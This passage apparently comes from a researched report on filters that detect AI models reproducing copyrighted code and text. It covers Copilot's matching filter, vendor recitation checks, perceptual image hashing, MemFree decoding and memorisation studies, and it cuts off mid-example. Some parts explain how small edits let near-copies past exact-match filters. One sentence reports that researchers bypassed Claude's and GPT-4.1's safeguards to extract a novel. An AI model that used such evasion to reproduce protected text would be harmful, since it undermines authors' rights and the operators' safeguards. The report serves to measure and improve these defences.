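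Thousands of files contain the line because it is the conventional way to start a web page built with the React library. A developer gains nothing if Copilot withholds it, but might like to know where it comes from. At 65 characters, it would be too short to block unless it was matched together with the code around it. Critics had also complained that blocking missed copied code. The most prominent was the computer scientist Tim Davis, who reported that Copilot had produced his code with the blocking option switched on.

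GitHub (2023) then began testing code referencing, which lets users see a match and the repositories that contain it. The filter has only 10 to 20 milliseconds to search billions of files, which is too little time for methods such as running the code.

GitHub also found that Copilot almost never produced a match inside an existing application, where it had plenty of surrounding code to adapt to, but did so far more often in an empty or nearly empty file. Matching code frequently appeared in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences. A reference therefore shows where the code occurs, but not necessarily where the model learned it or who wrote it first.

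GitHub had offered to protect business customers against copyright claims if they blocked matching suggestions. When it made code referencing generally available in chat and in the editor, it extended this protection to customers who allowed matches, provided they complied with the cited licences. The filter's definition of a match can therefore affect who bears the legal risk.

Copilot's coding agent can only label matching code, not block it. GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) that the agent, since renamed the cloud agent, would highlight matches in its session logs and link to the original code, even for users who had chosen to block matches. GitHub's list of policies marks two Copilot products as supporting the policy on matching code "only in annotate mode". GitHub does not explain why, but one likely reason is that an agent builds each step on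 the last, so deleting a block of code partway through could break whatever depends on it. A developer who reviews the finished code but not the log may never see the label.

### GitHub's 2021 study of recitation

The filter grew out of a study from Copilot's trial period. Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer at GitHub, wanted to know how often Copilot recited its training data. Nearly 300 employees had been using it in their daily work, and Ziegler examined 453,780 Python suggestions it had made by May 7, 2021.

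First, an automatic screen split the code into "words", counting each bracket or punctuation mark as a word and ignoring spaces and line breaks. It kept a suggestion only if at least 60 words appeared in the same order in the training data. That is roughly six lines, at about ten words per line. Text that the user had already typed counted towards the 60. The screen left 473 suggestions, about one in a thousand.

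Ziegler then sorted these by hand. Some were near repeats of another case, as when a developer typed a comment and Copilot offered almost the same code again. Without them, 185 remained. Another 144 fell into three groups:

- long repetitive sequences, such as the same web-page tag over and over
- standard lists, such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet
- common ways of doing a task that leave little room for variation, such as reading a list from a Wikipedia page with a popular tool

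Ziegler compared the last group to saying "I'm taking out the trash", which many people have said without quoting anyone. The remaining 41 suggestions had some specific overlap in code or comments, and Ziegler called them recitations. That is about one recitation for every ten weeks of one person's Copilot use, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks.

All 185 cases were matches under the screen's rule, but 78% were false positives by Ziegler's own standard. That standard is a matter of judgement, and Ziegler published the data and invited readers to sort the cases differently. Some developers helped with the sorting and flagged doubts about only 34 cases. This shows how sure they were, but not whether two people sorting separately would have agreed.

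The recitations were mostly code that many people had already copied. Each of the 41 appeared in at least ten files, and 35 of them appeared in more than a hundred. In one case, Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GPL, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. This does not show that Copilot rarely reproduced obscure code, because the screen would have missed a copy with every third word changed. Copilot's models have also changed many times since 2021.

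The study's threshold of 60 words is probably close to the one in the later product. By Ziegler's count, `fee` has 14 words in 37 characters, and at that density 60 words take up about 160 characters, including spaces. Ziegler chose 60 because "we must set the cut somewhere" and shorter overlaps seemed unlikely to be very interesting. Most of the interesting cases were well above the threshold.

### Microsoft's protected material detection

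Microsoft sells a version of Copilot's check to other companies as part of Azure AI Content Safety, a service for screening what AI systems produce. GitHub says it made its code referencing interface available there. Microsoft warns that the service's index only includes GitHub code up to April 6, 2023. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Quickstart* gave the date as November 6, 2021. A function published in 2024 could therefore match in Copilot but pass in a product that relies on the Azure service.

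For text, Microsoft publishes limits that vary with the kind of work. More than 11 words of a song's lyrics count as harmful. For news, the limit is 200 characters, perhaps 35 words, and covers both verbatim text and text "substantially similar" to a passage in an article. For recipes, ingredient lists and basic instructions are acceptable, but an anecdote, an inventive name or a creative description of the steps counts as a match at 40 characters or more.

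The limits for recipes follow a distinction in copyright law, which gives little or no protection to a list of ingredients. A copied ingredient list and a copied anecdote may score equally high on a similarity measure, so the filter also needs some way to identify which part of a recipe the text comes from. Some of the other rules don't depend on matching. For example, instructions for getting around a newspaper's paywall count as harmful even if they resemble no existing text.

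Microsoft does not disclose how the service measures substantial similarity, or which songs, articles and recipes the service checks for. Microsoft says "selected web content" means pages from a single site, the health publisher WebMD. If a model reproduced a long page from another health site, the text filter would apparently let it through, unless the page also counted as news, lyrics or a recipe.

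### Amazon and Google

Amazon says less about its rule and gives no similarity measure, threshold or minimum length. AWS's *Using code references*, a guide to the coding assistant Amazon Q, says that a suggestion "may be similar to publicly available code". When one is, the assistant logs the licence, the source and the fragment of the suggestion that it attributes to the source.

AWS's older description of the same feature, from when the assistant was called CodeWhisperer, mentions suggestions similar to open-source training data. If Amazon still compares suggestions with that data alone, a match would mean that the suggestion resembles code the model could have memorised, and the feature would miss other public code. A match in Copilot doesn't imply that the model could have memorised the code, because GitHub's index covers public code whether or not the model trained on it.

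Users of Amazon Q can switch off suggestions that have references, and in Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, the assistant always leaves them out. Kiro is Amazon's newer coding tool. Its *Code references* describes similar code in the same way, but Kiro leaves references off by default. The setting reads "Allow Kiro to generate code with references", which suggests that Kiro withholds matching code unless the user ticks the box, though Amazon does not say so explicitly.

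Google's filter can cut an answer short. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, a reference guide for developers who use its Gemini models, lists the reasons a model may stop writing. One of them, RECITATION, means that the content "may be a recitation from a source", and images have a separate code. A response can also include citations, which give the start and end of each quoted passage and its source's address, title, licence and publication date.

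Google Cloud says its products cite a source when they "directly quote at length", but doesn't say how long a quotation must be. Programmers who use Gemini Code Assist can choose not to receive code that matches a cited source. Google's *Generative Code Assistance* says that if the same content appears on several pages, Google tries to point to a popular one. That helps a reader find the text, but the page may not be the author's.

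A complaint on Google's developer forum, *RECITATION just started out the blue*, gives some idea of how the recitation check behaves. The user, Martin_Phee, reported using a Gemini 1.5 model to extract content from thousands of documents on the US Food and Drug Administration's website. The model began to stop with the RECITATION code and named a patent application as the source. The user had supplied the text and wanted it back. A reply said the output may have resembled copyrighted material in the training data and suggested making the prompt more distinctive. This is a single report about an old model.

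### OLMoTrace

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes both its OLMo language models and their training data, so its tracing tool can compare a response with everything the model learned from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool highlights matching passages in the response and shows the documents that contain them, but it doesn't block anything.

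The search is fast because Ai2 has sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a passage, the program looks up where the passage would fall in that order, like a word in a dictionary. The longest match begins at one of the two neighbouring entries, because sorting puts the text that shares the most opening tokens with the passage right beside that place. Each lookup takes about 40 steps, and the program can look up every position in the response at once. A typical response of about 450 tokens takes four and a half seconds, which is acceptable for a tool that users open on request but hundreds of times Copilot's time limit.

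The program then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. A match may not begin or end partway through a word, and it may not continue past a full stop or a line break. These rules suit prose, but in code they limit each match to one line, so if a model copied a twenty-line function, the program would find up to twenty separate matches. Copilot's filter, by contrast, ignored line breaks from the start.

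A long response contains many matches, most of them uninteresting, and OLMoTrace keeps only the least probable. It calculates a match's probability by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. Two words that each make up a thousandth of the training data give one in a million, and a third such word gives one in a billion, so long matches with rare words get the lowest probabilities. The program keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the response, or 23 matches for a response of 450 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well they fit the whole conversation. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest matches, but those led to less relevant documents.

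Even so, an exact match doesn't guarantee a relevant source. GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant to the conversation. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking a newer model for a short biography of himself. None of the documents looked relevant to him. One was about somebody else, though the tool had correctly matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as the cause of a response, or as citations that support it.

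### Matching known images

Safety filters also use reference collections, mainly for images. Online platforms keep lists of known illegal pictures, such as images of child sexual abuse, and check new pictures against them. An ordinary hash, like the ones in winnowing, works poorly for this. McKeown and Buchanan (2022) point out in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* that changing one bit of a file is enough to defeat it. Saving a photograph at a slightly lower quality changes far more than one bit, although a viewer may notice no difference.

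A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of how an image looks, and similar images should get similar fingerprints. One widely used method is PDQ, which Facebook released to the public in 2019. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) explains how it works. Put simply, the program averages small areas of the image, then describes the result as a mixture of patterns of light and dark, which gives a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Numbers above the median become 1s and the rest become 0s, producing a 256-bit fingerprint.

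To compare two fingerprints, a program counts the positions where they differ, which is called the Hamming distance. For example, the distance between 10110010 and 10010110 is 2. The fingerprints of two unrelated images should differ in about 128 of their 256 bits. PDQ's instructions, as quoted in a version of the program on pkg.go.dev, recommend treating images as a match at a distance of 31 or less. They also recommend discarding fingerprints with a quality score of 49 or less, because an image that is mostly one colour has too few features to identify it.

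If each bit were an independent coin toss, two unrelated images would fall within that distance about once in 10³⁷ comparisons. Real images are less random than that. When McKeown and Buchanan compared each of a million photographs with 50 others, PDQ's distances clustered tightly around one half, but some distances occurred more often than chance would predict. Other methods did much worse. One that relies on colour gave each of three fingerprints to more than 20,000 different photographs. A platform that checked millions of uploads against such a fingerprint would get far too many accidental matches to handle.

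Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) mentions another advantage. A program can compare fingerprints without the original image, so companies can share fingerprints of illegal images without sharing the images themselves.

Two images count as the same under a perceptual hash if they are the same picture, even after some processing. Two tourists' photographs of the Eiffel Tower should not match, although both show the same thing. But some changes that hardly matter to a viewer greatly alter the hash. In earlier tests that McKeown and Buchanan review, compressing an image had little effect on most methods, while mirroring, rotating or cropping it affected them much more. Platforms have also removed innocent pictures after a match.

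McKeown and Buchanan could not test PhotoDNA, the Microsoft system that has become the usual standard for detecting images of child abuse, because Microsoft controls access to it. Few details of how it works are public. This secrecy may make the system harder to evade, but it prevents outsiders from measuring its errors.

### How a trained classifier differs

An image generator can produce a harmful picture that resembles no known one, and a filter that matches perceptual hashes would let it through. For new material, operators use classifiers trained on examples that people have labelled, such as violent and non-violent images. A classifier estimates how likely new content is to belong to each class, without comparing it with any particular item.

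A response from Gemini can include the results of both kinds of check. The citations give the address of a source that the response matched. The safety ratings give a category of harm, a probability from negligible to high, a severity, and whether the rating caused a block. They give no address because this check doesn't match the response to a source. The same system can also check for words on a list supplied by the developer, which is the simplest form of exact matching.

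A classifier treats two pieces of content alike if it assigns both to the same class. A photograph of a battlefield and a scene from a horror film could both get a high score for violence, though nobody would call one a copy of the other. A classifier for malicious code could likewise flag two programs that share no code and do different kinds of damage.

A person who disputes a match can compare the two items and ask whether they are the same. With a classifier, there is no second item to compare, so the dispute is about where the class begins and ends. That boundary depends on the people who labelled the examples and on the threshold. Google lets developers choose the thresholds, but for images from Gemini 2.0 it overrides a lower setting if it detects a child in the picture.

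### What the makers do not disclose

| Filter | Unit compared | Rule | Reference collection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Suggestion and surrounding code, about 150 characters | A match or "near match", which GitHub does not define | Public GitHub repositories, refreshed every few months | Discards the suggestion or shows a reference; the cloud agent only labels |
| Microsoft, code | Generated code | A match; minimum length not given | GitHub code up to April 6, 2023 | Flags the match for the customer's system to handle |
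| Microsoft, text | Passages of generated text | Over 11 words of lyrics; over 200 characters of news or WebMD pages; 40 or more characters of creative recipe text | Lyrics, news, recipes and WebMD pages; full list not disclosed | Flags the match for the customer's system to handle |
| Amazon Q and Kiro | Code suggestion | "Similar", not defined | Public code, possibly only training data | Logs a reference or leaves the suggestion out |
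| Google Gemini | Passages of a response | Quotation "at length", length not given | Web pages and code repositories; extent not disclosed | Cites the source or stops the response |
| OLMoTrace | Runs of tokens | Exact match, keeping the least probable | The model's full training data | Highlights the text and shows documents |
| PDQ | 256-bit image fingerprints | At most 31 bits differ | The operator's list of known images | The operator decides |
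| Gemini's safety ratings | A whole response | Score for a category of harm above a threshold | None | Rates or blocks the response |

Only OLMoTrace and PDQ have rules that an outsider could apply and expect to get the same answer. None of the companies behind the four commercial provenance filters documents its filter's false positive or false negative rate, or whether the filter normalises names. A customer could not tell from the documentation whether Copilot, Amazon Q or Gemini would recognise a long function that a model reproduced from a public repository with every variable renamed.

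One technical reason to stay close to the text is speed. Another is that a filter that names sources has to match the output to a specific one. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) built an experimental system that does tolerate renaming, described in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. It uses embeddings to pick the 100 most similar pieces of code from a large collection, then ranks them by their winnowing fingerprints. They trained it on fragments of 60 tokens, a length they took from Ziegler's study.

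They limited the system to Type 1 and Type 2 clones. They argue that once statements change as well as names, a piece of generated code may derive from one source or generalise from many, and there may be no single correct answer about where it came from. That is a good reason for a filter that gives credit to match only exact and renamed copies, though a weaker one for a filter that only blocks.

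## How much copied material does an exact-match filter miss?

In October 2022, Tim Davis, a computer science professor at Texas A&M University, complained on Twitter that Copilot "emits large chunks of my copyrighted code". He had set Copilot to block suggestions that matched public code. According to DevClass, a news site for software developers, he had typed a short comment asking for a sparse matrix transpose, and Copilot's top suggestion closely matched code he had already published. (A sparse matrix is a grid of mostly zeros, and transposing it swaps its rows and columns.)

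Alex Graveley, the engineer who invented Copilot, replied that the suggestion and Davis's code were "similar, but different." Graveley also called it a tough problem and said scalable solutions were welcome.

Graveley and Davis could both be right, because they applied different standards. Graveley compared two texts and found differences. Davis objected that Copilot gave no attribution or licence, and whether these were required depends on where the code came from. The suggestion also included comments like Davis's, such as a note on where to place each entry. Any correct transpose has to move the entry in row i, column j to row j, column i, but programmers can explain that step in different words, so the comments are better evidence of copying than the steps are.

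Ryan, a member of Copilot's product team, suggested two explanations in an online discussion. Copilot might have picked up similar code from other files open in Davis's editor, or the code might appear many times in public repositories. The first seems unlikely, since another developer got similar results. The second could explain why the model had learned the code, but it makes the filter's failure more puzzling, because GitHub compares suggestions with public repositories.

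Small differences could explain the failure. If a filter blocks only exact runs of 150 characters or more, a copied function of 1,500 characters would pass with ten evenly spaced characters changed, even though 99.3% of it would be identical. Nobody outside GitHub can tell whether this happened to Davis's code, because GitHub has not defined the "near match" that its filter should also catch.

### A filter that checks every token

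Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues probably ran the first systematic test of the problem in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). The exact rule behind Copilot's filter and the model's training data were secret, so they built a much stricter filter, MemFree decoding, for models with public training data.

A simple filter compares the model's whole finished output with the training data. If the output begins as a copy and then diverges, the whole doesn't match and the filter lets it through. If the output does match, the model has to generate another, but it may produce the same memorised passage again if it assigns that passage a very high probability.

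MemFree avoids both problems by checking each token as the model writes it:

1. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
2. The program takes the most probable token and joins it to the nine before it, which makes a 10-gram.
3. It looks up that 10-gram in a record of the training data.
4. If the 10-gram is there, the program sets the token's probability to zero and tries the next most probable one.
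5. If the 10-gram is not there, the program adds the token to the output and moves on.

One lookup per candidate is enough, because the program has already checked all the earlier 10-grams. A limit of ten tokens is strict enough to stop a model from completing the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog."

The record has to be small and fast, but the training data, a public collection called the Pile, takes up about 800 gigabytes. Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a 10-gram, the program puts it through seven hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a 10-gram, the program reads the bits at its seven positions. If any of them is 0, the program never added that 10-gram, because adding it would have set all seven to 1. If all seven are 1, the 10-gram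 is probably in the record, but adding other 10-grams may have set those bits.

A Bloom filter can therefore report a 10-gram that nobody added, but it can't miss one that somebody did. In other words, its lookups produce false positives but no false negatives. For N items and a false positive rate of p, the number of bits it needs is

m = −N · ln p / (ln 2)²

With p at 1%, this comes to about 9.6 bits per 10-gram, however long the words are. Ippolito and colleagues saved more space by leaving out rare 10-grams, since models mostly memorise text that recurs. This reduced the record to 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 for every 10-gram in the Pile. A single processor core could do 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds, so the method is fast enough for a company to use.

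In a test of MemFree, GPT-Neo models received the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and wrote the next 50. The passages came from a set that deliberately included a lot of heavily repeated text. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without MemFree and four with it. All four came from text that occurs fewer than ten times in the Pile and was therefore missing from MemFree's record.

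### Near-copies that pass

By the standard of exact matching, MemFree was close to perfect. But some of its outputs were still close copies of the original passage.

This happens because the model can return to the original text immediately after a blocked token. The next nine 10-grams all contain the substitute token, so they are unlikely to match anything in the record, and the model can write nine more tokens of the original before the program blocks another. Changing one token in ten is therefore enough to get past the filter. A 50-token passage altered this way keeps 90% of its tokens and, if no token repeats, scores 0.76 on BLEU, the n-gram measure from machine translation.

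The changes were often trivial, such as a spelling mistake, different punctuation or "&" for "and". Most outputs needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens. MemFree did make most memorised passages less similar to their originals, especially those that recur most often in the Pile. But for 0.16% of passages, it raised the similarity score by more than 0.1, because the substitute token happened to lead the model back towards the original.

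Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as a near-copy if its BLEU score was above 0.75, a threshold they chose after reading examples. One output that scored 0.79 repeats an anecdote about the Greek meaning of "nostalgia" almost word for word, but leaves out the quotation marks and one stray word. In models running without MemFree, they found up to twice as many memorised passages with this threshold as with exact matching. In the worst case, a filter that blocked only exact copies of the 50 tokens would therefore miss about half of the memorised passages.

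The researchers caution that their threshold may miss some copied passages and count others that a human judge might not see as copies. In an appendix, they report that every example they inspected above 0.75 was clearly memorised, as were some below it. But they judged examples from their own experiment, with the original text beside them, and did not ask anyone else to judge. The factor of two therefore depends on their own sense of what counts as a copy.

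Ippolito and colleagues also tested Copilot with its blocking option switched on. When the surrounding code was in a different style, Copilot continued in that style, and near-copies of well-known code got through. Some got through without any change of style because Copilot had changed the capitalization, made small mistakes or changed the white space. It was surprising that white-space changes made a difference, since GitHub said its filter ignored white space. The researchers suspect that Copilot had replaced tabs with spaces. These results from 2022 don't show how often near-copies get through today.

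### Near-verbatim text from books

Later research on books by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gives more precise figures. They gave a model 50 tokens from a known text and examined the 50 tokens it might write next. They counted a continuation as near-verbatim if five or fewer token edits would turn it into the original.

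One way to measure near-verbatim copying is to add up the probabilities of all the slightly altered and exact copies of a passage that a model could produce. The passage counts as extractable if the total is at least one in a thousand. There are too many versions to check them all, because replacing just two tokens in a 50-token continuation already allows more than a trillion. In practice, the total includes only the versions found by a search for the most probable ones, so the true total may be higher.

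The model Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of reproducing one 50-token passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, and at least a 72% chance of reproducing it exactly or near-verbatim. A filter that blocked only exact matches would therefore stop no more than about a fifth of the copies of this passage.

Over the whole novel, the larger Llama 2 70B had 4,324 extractable passages. Exact matching would have missed 1,606 of them, or 37%, because the probability of generating the exact text was below one in a thousand. Cooper and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 32B on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. Exact matching found 1.42% of the passages to be extractable and near-verbatim matching found 2.57%, so exact matching missed about 45% of the extractable passages. Wikipedia passages written after the model's training produced almost no matches of either kind, so near-verbatim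 matching was not just picking up predictable prose.

Some of the misses would be easy to fix. A typical difference was a space after a dash, as in "money— that" for "money—that", which a filter could ignore by removing spaces before comparing. Other differences involved spelling, punctuation or small changes in sentence structure. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from several editions of the book. If so, some of these "errors" could be exact copies of an edition they didn't compare with.

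A shorter minimum match length would also catch more copied text. If a 50-token passage contains one edit, at least 25 tokens in a row must match, and even with five edits, at least eight in a row must match. A filter that looked for runs of eight tokens would catch every passage that counts as near-verbatim by this definition, but it would also flag many ordinary phrases.

### Comparing a whole book

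A 50-token test is a poor measure of how much of a book a model can reproduce in one go. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) needed a definition that worked for texts of tens of thousands of words, where a single missing word would make an exact comparison fail.

Their program first finds the runs of words that the book and the model's output share, in the same order. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. The gaps must be similar in length in both texts, and the words inside them don't count as copied. The final score is the number of copied words divided by the length of the book.

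In an example from *Frankenstein*, the shared text was split into six runs. Even after the program joined the closest ones, none reached 100 words, so a filter with a 100-word minimum would have missed them all. A second round of joining combined them into one passage of 141 copied words.

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models. These are their figures for the first Harry Potter novel:

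| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The figures for most of the other books were much lower, often below 10%. But a small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words.

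The definition is deliberately strict, so it misses some copies. It excludes text that the model reproduced in the wrong order, as well as all retellings. When GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene with the same characters, pale figures among the trees and sword fight. The continuation scored 0% because no passage was close enough to the original wording, though a reader might well say that the model had copied the scene.

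Exact matching can still reveal a lot when a model has memorised a book thoroughly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) compared 14 models on 200 books, counting only exact continuations of 50 tokens, and still found that Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most of several books. The matching rule matters more for books that a model has memorised less thoroughly.

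### The same logic in different code

A near-verbatim rule still needs most of the words to match. With code, a model can keep the logic and change almost everything else. Meeus and colleagues measured how often that happens. In their terms, a model has functionally memorised a function if three conditions hold:

- SIM_func(x, x_T) ≥ 0.8
- SIM_text(x, x_T) < 0.75
- SIM_func(x, x_R) < 0.8

Here x is the original function from the training data, x_T is the version written by the model under test, and x_R is the reference model's version. SIM_func is the share of test inputs on which two functions give the same result, and SIM_text is the BLEU score, with the threshold Ippolito and colleagues used. The tested model's version must behave like the original without being a near-verbatim copy, and the reference model must fail to write one that behaves the same way.

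The last condition is meant to separate memory from ability, since a good model can often write an equivalent function without having seen the original. Ideally, the reference model would have exactly the same training except for the function in question. Retraining a large model for each function would cost far too much, so Meeus and colleagues used the versions from before the further training instead.

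The four models tested were OLMo 3 in two sizes, StarCoder and CrystalCoder. The functions were 10 to 50 lines long and written in Python, Java, C, Rust or Go. Each model received the first line of a function and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, then wrote the rest of the function.

A coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, then tested the results. It read the original function and designed ten inputs to cover its branches, without looking at the two generated versions. It ran all three versions on those inputs. The agent reached a conclusion for about 80% of the functions in Rust, a lower share than in the other languages.

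One of the originals calculates sales commission in three Bulgarian cities, Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. It loops through a table of four sales thresholds per city, each with its own rate. OLMo 3 32B wrote a function with no loop and a different table, but with the same cities, the same thresholds and almost exactly the same rates, which a programmer could hardly arrive at by skill alone. The function scored only 0.26 on BLEU, yet gave the same result as the original on 80% of the inputs. The reference model's function used made-up flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, and its results never matched the original's.

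Across all models and languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met the three conditions. The rates for OLMo 3 32B ranged from 1.0% to 3.4% and were highest in C and Rust. The smaller OLMo model ranged from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the two older models from 0.3% to 0.5%. When Meeus and colleagues counted near-verbatim copies in the same way, leaving out those the reference model also produced, they found 0.3% to 1.0%.

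The two methods mostly found different functions. For OLMo 3 32B, BLEU missed 92.2% of the functions identified by running the code. Of the functions that BLEU identified, 66.9% did not behave like the original. Many of these shared only routine code or descriptive comments, but some were copies by almost any human standard. One original looked up book ratings on the website Goodreads, with the access key written into the code. The model reproduced the function nearly word for word but replaced the key with a variable. The copy's BLEU score was 0.88, but it scored 0 on the behaviour test because the requests it sent were no longer identical. An author comparing the two would probably not care about that difference.

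### Can a cheaper measure find the same functions?

Because running the code is so slow, Meeus and colleagues checked whether faster measures could give similar answers. They treated the results of running the code as correct and set each measure's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of non-equivalent functions. The table shows the share of equivalent functions each measure found at that threshold. The first column of figures is for the main Python collection, and the second gives the range across another Python collection and the other four languages.

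| Measure | Main Python collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 26% | 14–27% |
| BLEU | 29% | 15–28% |
| Tree edit similarity (TSED) | 30% | 16–29% |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 34% | 8–30% |
| Embeddings, four models | 27–30% | 14–31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge, best prompt | 60% | 26–41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, best prompt | 68% | Not reported |

The measures that account for structure or meaning did hardly better than plain text comparison. CodeBLEU's lead over BLEU in the main Python collection is well within the margin of error, which is wide because only 89 of the 4,510 functions there were equivalent. CodeBLEU's 8% is for Rust, where a software fault stops it from following data through the body of a function. Embeddings did no better than BLEU in the main collection, probably because they also give high scores to functions that only share a topic.

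Language models did much better as judges, but their results depended heavily on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 68% of the equivalent functions with one prompt and 37% with another. The Llama judge was much weaker outside the main Python collection, so the 68% figure may not hold for other languages.

Even at a 1% false positive rate, roughly four in ten of the functions flagged by the best judge would be mistakes. Of the 4,510 functions, 4,421 were not equivalent, so the judge would wrongly flag about 44 of them, while correctly flagging about 60 of the 89 equivalent ones. With BLEU at the same rate, more than six in ten flagged functions would be mistakes. A filter could use a judge to narrow down the candidates and then run their code, but it would still miss the third of equivalent functions that the judge had not flagged.

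### What the percentages apply to

The figures of 0.3% to 3.4% apply to functions that Meeus and colleagues selected for their specific logic, because a leak of such code would matter most to its owner. These were only 7% to 10% of the functions they sampled, so the figures don't give a rate for code in general.

The prompts also came straight from the training data. A programmer would rarely type a function's exact first line after the same 250 tokens of code. The study shows what a model can reproduce from such a prompt, but this kind of copying is probably much less common in normal use.

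The reference models are only approximate, so the study could overcount or undercount memorised functions. The later version of a model had also learned from a lot of other code, so it may have improved at programming and written some of the equivalent functions without having memorised them. Some of the functions were already in the earlier version's training data, and the study would not count a function that both versions had memorised.

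Even the behaviour test's scores depend on which coding agent runs it. When Meeus and colleagues repeated the test with other agents, the scores from different agents correlated at 0.74 to 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The agents had the same instructions but designed different inputs.

It is also not always clear whose code the model has reproduced. Meeus and colleagues used embeddings to search the training data for functions similar in meaning to the originals. Python functions that the model had reproduced in different code had an average of 83 similar functions, compared with 14 for functions it had not reproduced. Some of these may only share a subject, but at least three had very similar logic to the commission function, each written differently. The commission function is therefore probably a programming exercise with many published solutions rather than one company's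 private pay scale. Even if a provenance filter detected the commission rates in a model's output, it would still be unclear which programmer to credit.

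## What do code clone benchmarks show about measures of meaning?

A filter that compared what programs do would catch copies that text matching misses, but running the code takes minutes per function. A designer might instead train a model to predict, from the text alone, whether two programs do the same job. This requires a large collection of program pairs labeled as doing the same job or not, some for training and others for testing. Researchers have published several such collections, called clone benchmarks, and one contains millions of pairs.

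The published results look encouraging. Researchers usually report F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 if a tool finds every clone and reports nothing else, and low if either precision or recall is low. Several trained models have scored 0.93 or more on BigCloneBench, one of the most popular benchmarks, which could easily lead a designer to conclude that comparing meaning is solved.

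A high F1 shows only that a model's answers agree with the benchmark's labels. It is good evidence that the model recognises meaning if the labels are correct and the model has no easier way to guess them, but BigCloneBench meets neither condition.

### Bellon's benchmark

The oldest benchmark in Svajlenko and Roy's survey came from a 2002 experiment. *Comparison and Evaluation of Clone Detection Tools*, by Bellon, Koschke and colleagues, describes running six clone detectors on eight C and Java programs with almost 850,000 lines of code in total. The tools proposed 325,935 pairs, and the researchers had to decide which were really clones. Accepting every proposed pair would have given all six tools perfect precision, and accepting only the pairs that all six found would have given them perfect recall.

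Stefan Bellon judged the proposed clone pairs by hand, without knowing which tool had proposed each one. At about 42 seconds per pair, he judged 2% of them in 77 hours. His reference set contained 4,319 clones, including some he had secretly planted in the programs. Because nobody judged the other 98%, a tool may report a real clone that is missing from the set. A precision score based on the set is therefore only a lower limit.

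The tools' relative results hardly changed between the first 1% of pairs and the second, which suggests that the sample was large enough to compare the tools. This consistency does not show that the labels were right, because the same person judged both halves of the sample. Later researchers found that other judges disagreed with some of the labels.

Bellon's benchmark can't test a measure of meaning, because the participants agreed to count only clones with similar text. They also counted a pair only if a programmer could replace both fragments with calls to one shared function. This rule makes sense for maintenance but less so for a provenance filter, because if a model copied the end of one function and the start of the next, the code's author would probably still want credit.

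### How BigCloneBench forms its pairs

At Bellon's pace, judging eight million pairs would take one person about 47 years of full-time work. BigCloneBench has more than eight million "true" clone pairs because its makers judged single methods instead. (A method is Java's version of a function.) The process, as Yu, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones*, was roughly this:

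1. The makers chose a job that many programs need to do, such as copying a file, and wrote a specification for it.
2. They wrote a sample method and picked out keywords and code patterns typical of the job.
3. They searched a collection of 25,000 Java projects for methods with those keywords and patterns.
4. Judges read the methods and decided which ones did the job.
5. A program paired every accepted method with every other method accepted for the same job, and labelled all of these pairs as clones.
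6. The program normalised the two methods in each pair and compared their lines, to assign the pair a clone type.

The first version covered 10 jobs, which the makers call functionalities, and the second covers 43.

This saves a lot of labour. If judges accept n methods as doing a given job, the program can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4,000 methods yield almost eight million. Svajlenko and Roy, who helped build the benchmark, argue that the strict specifications make the judgements less subjective. They also mention, as a possible disadvantage, that nobody inspected the pairs individually.

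Pairing also multiplies any mistake. If one of 4,000 accepted methods doesn't do the job, it creates 3,999 wrong pairs. Three experts took part in the labelling, but Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul report that 88% of the methods have a label from only one judge.

Even correct labels can produce bad pairs. Here are three invented methods in simplified Java:

```
void copy(Path from, Path to) {        // copies a file
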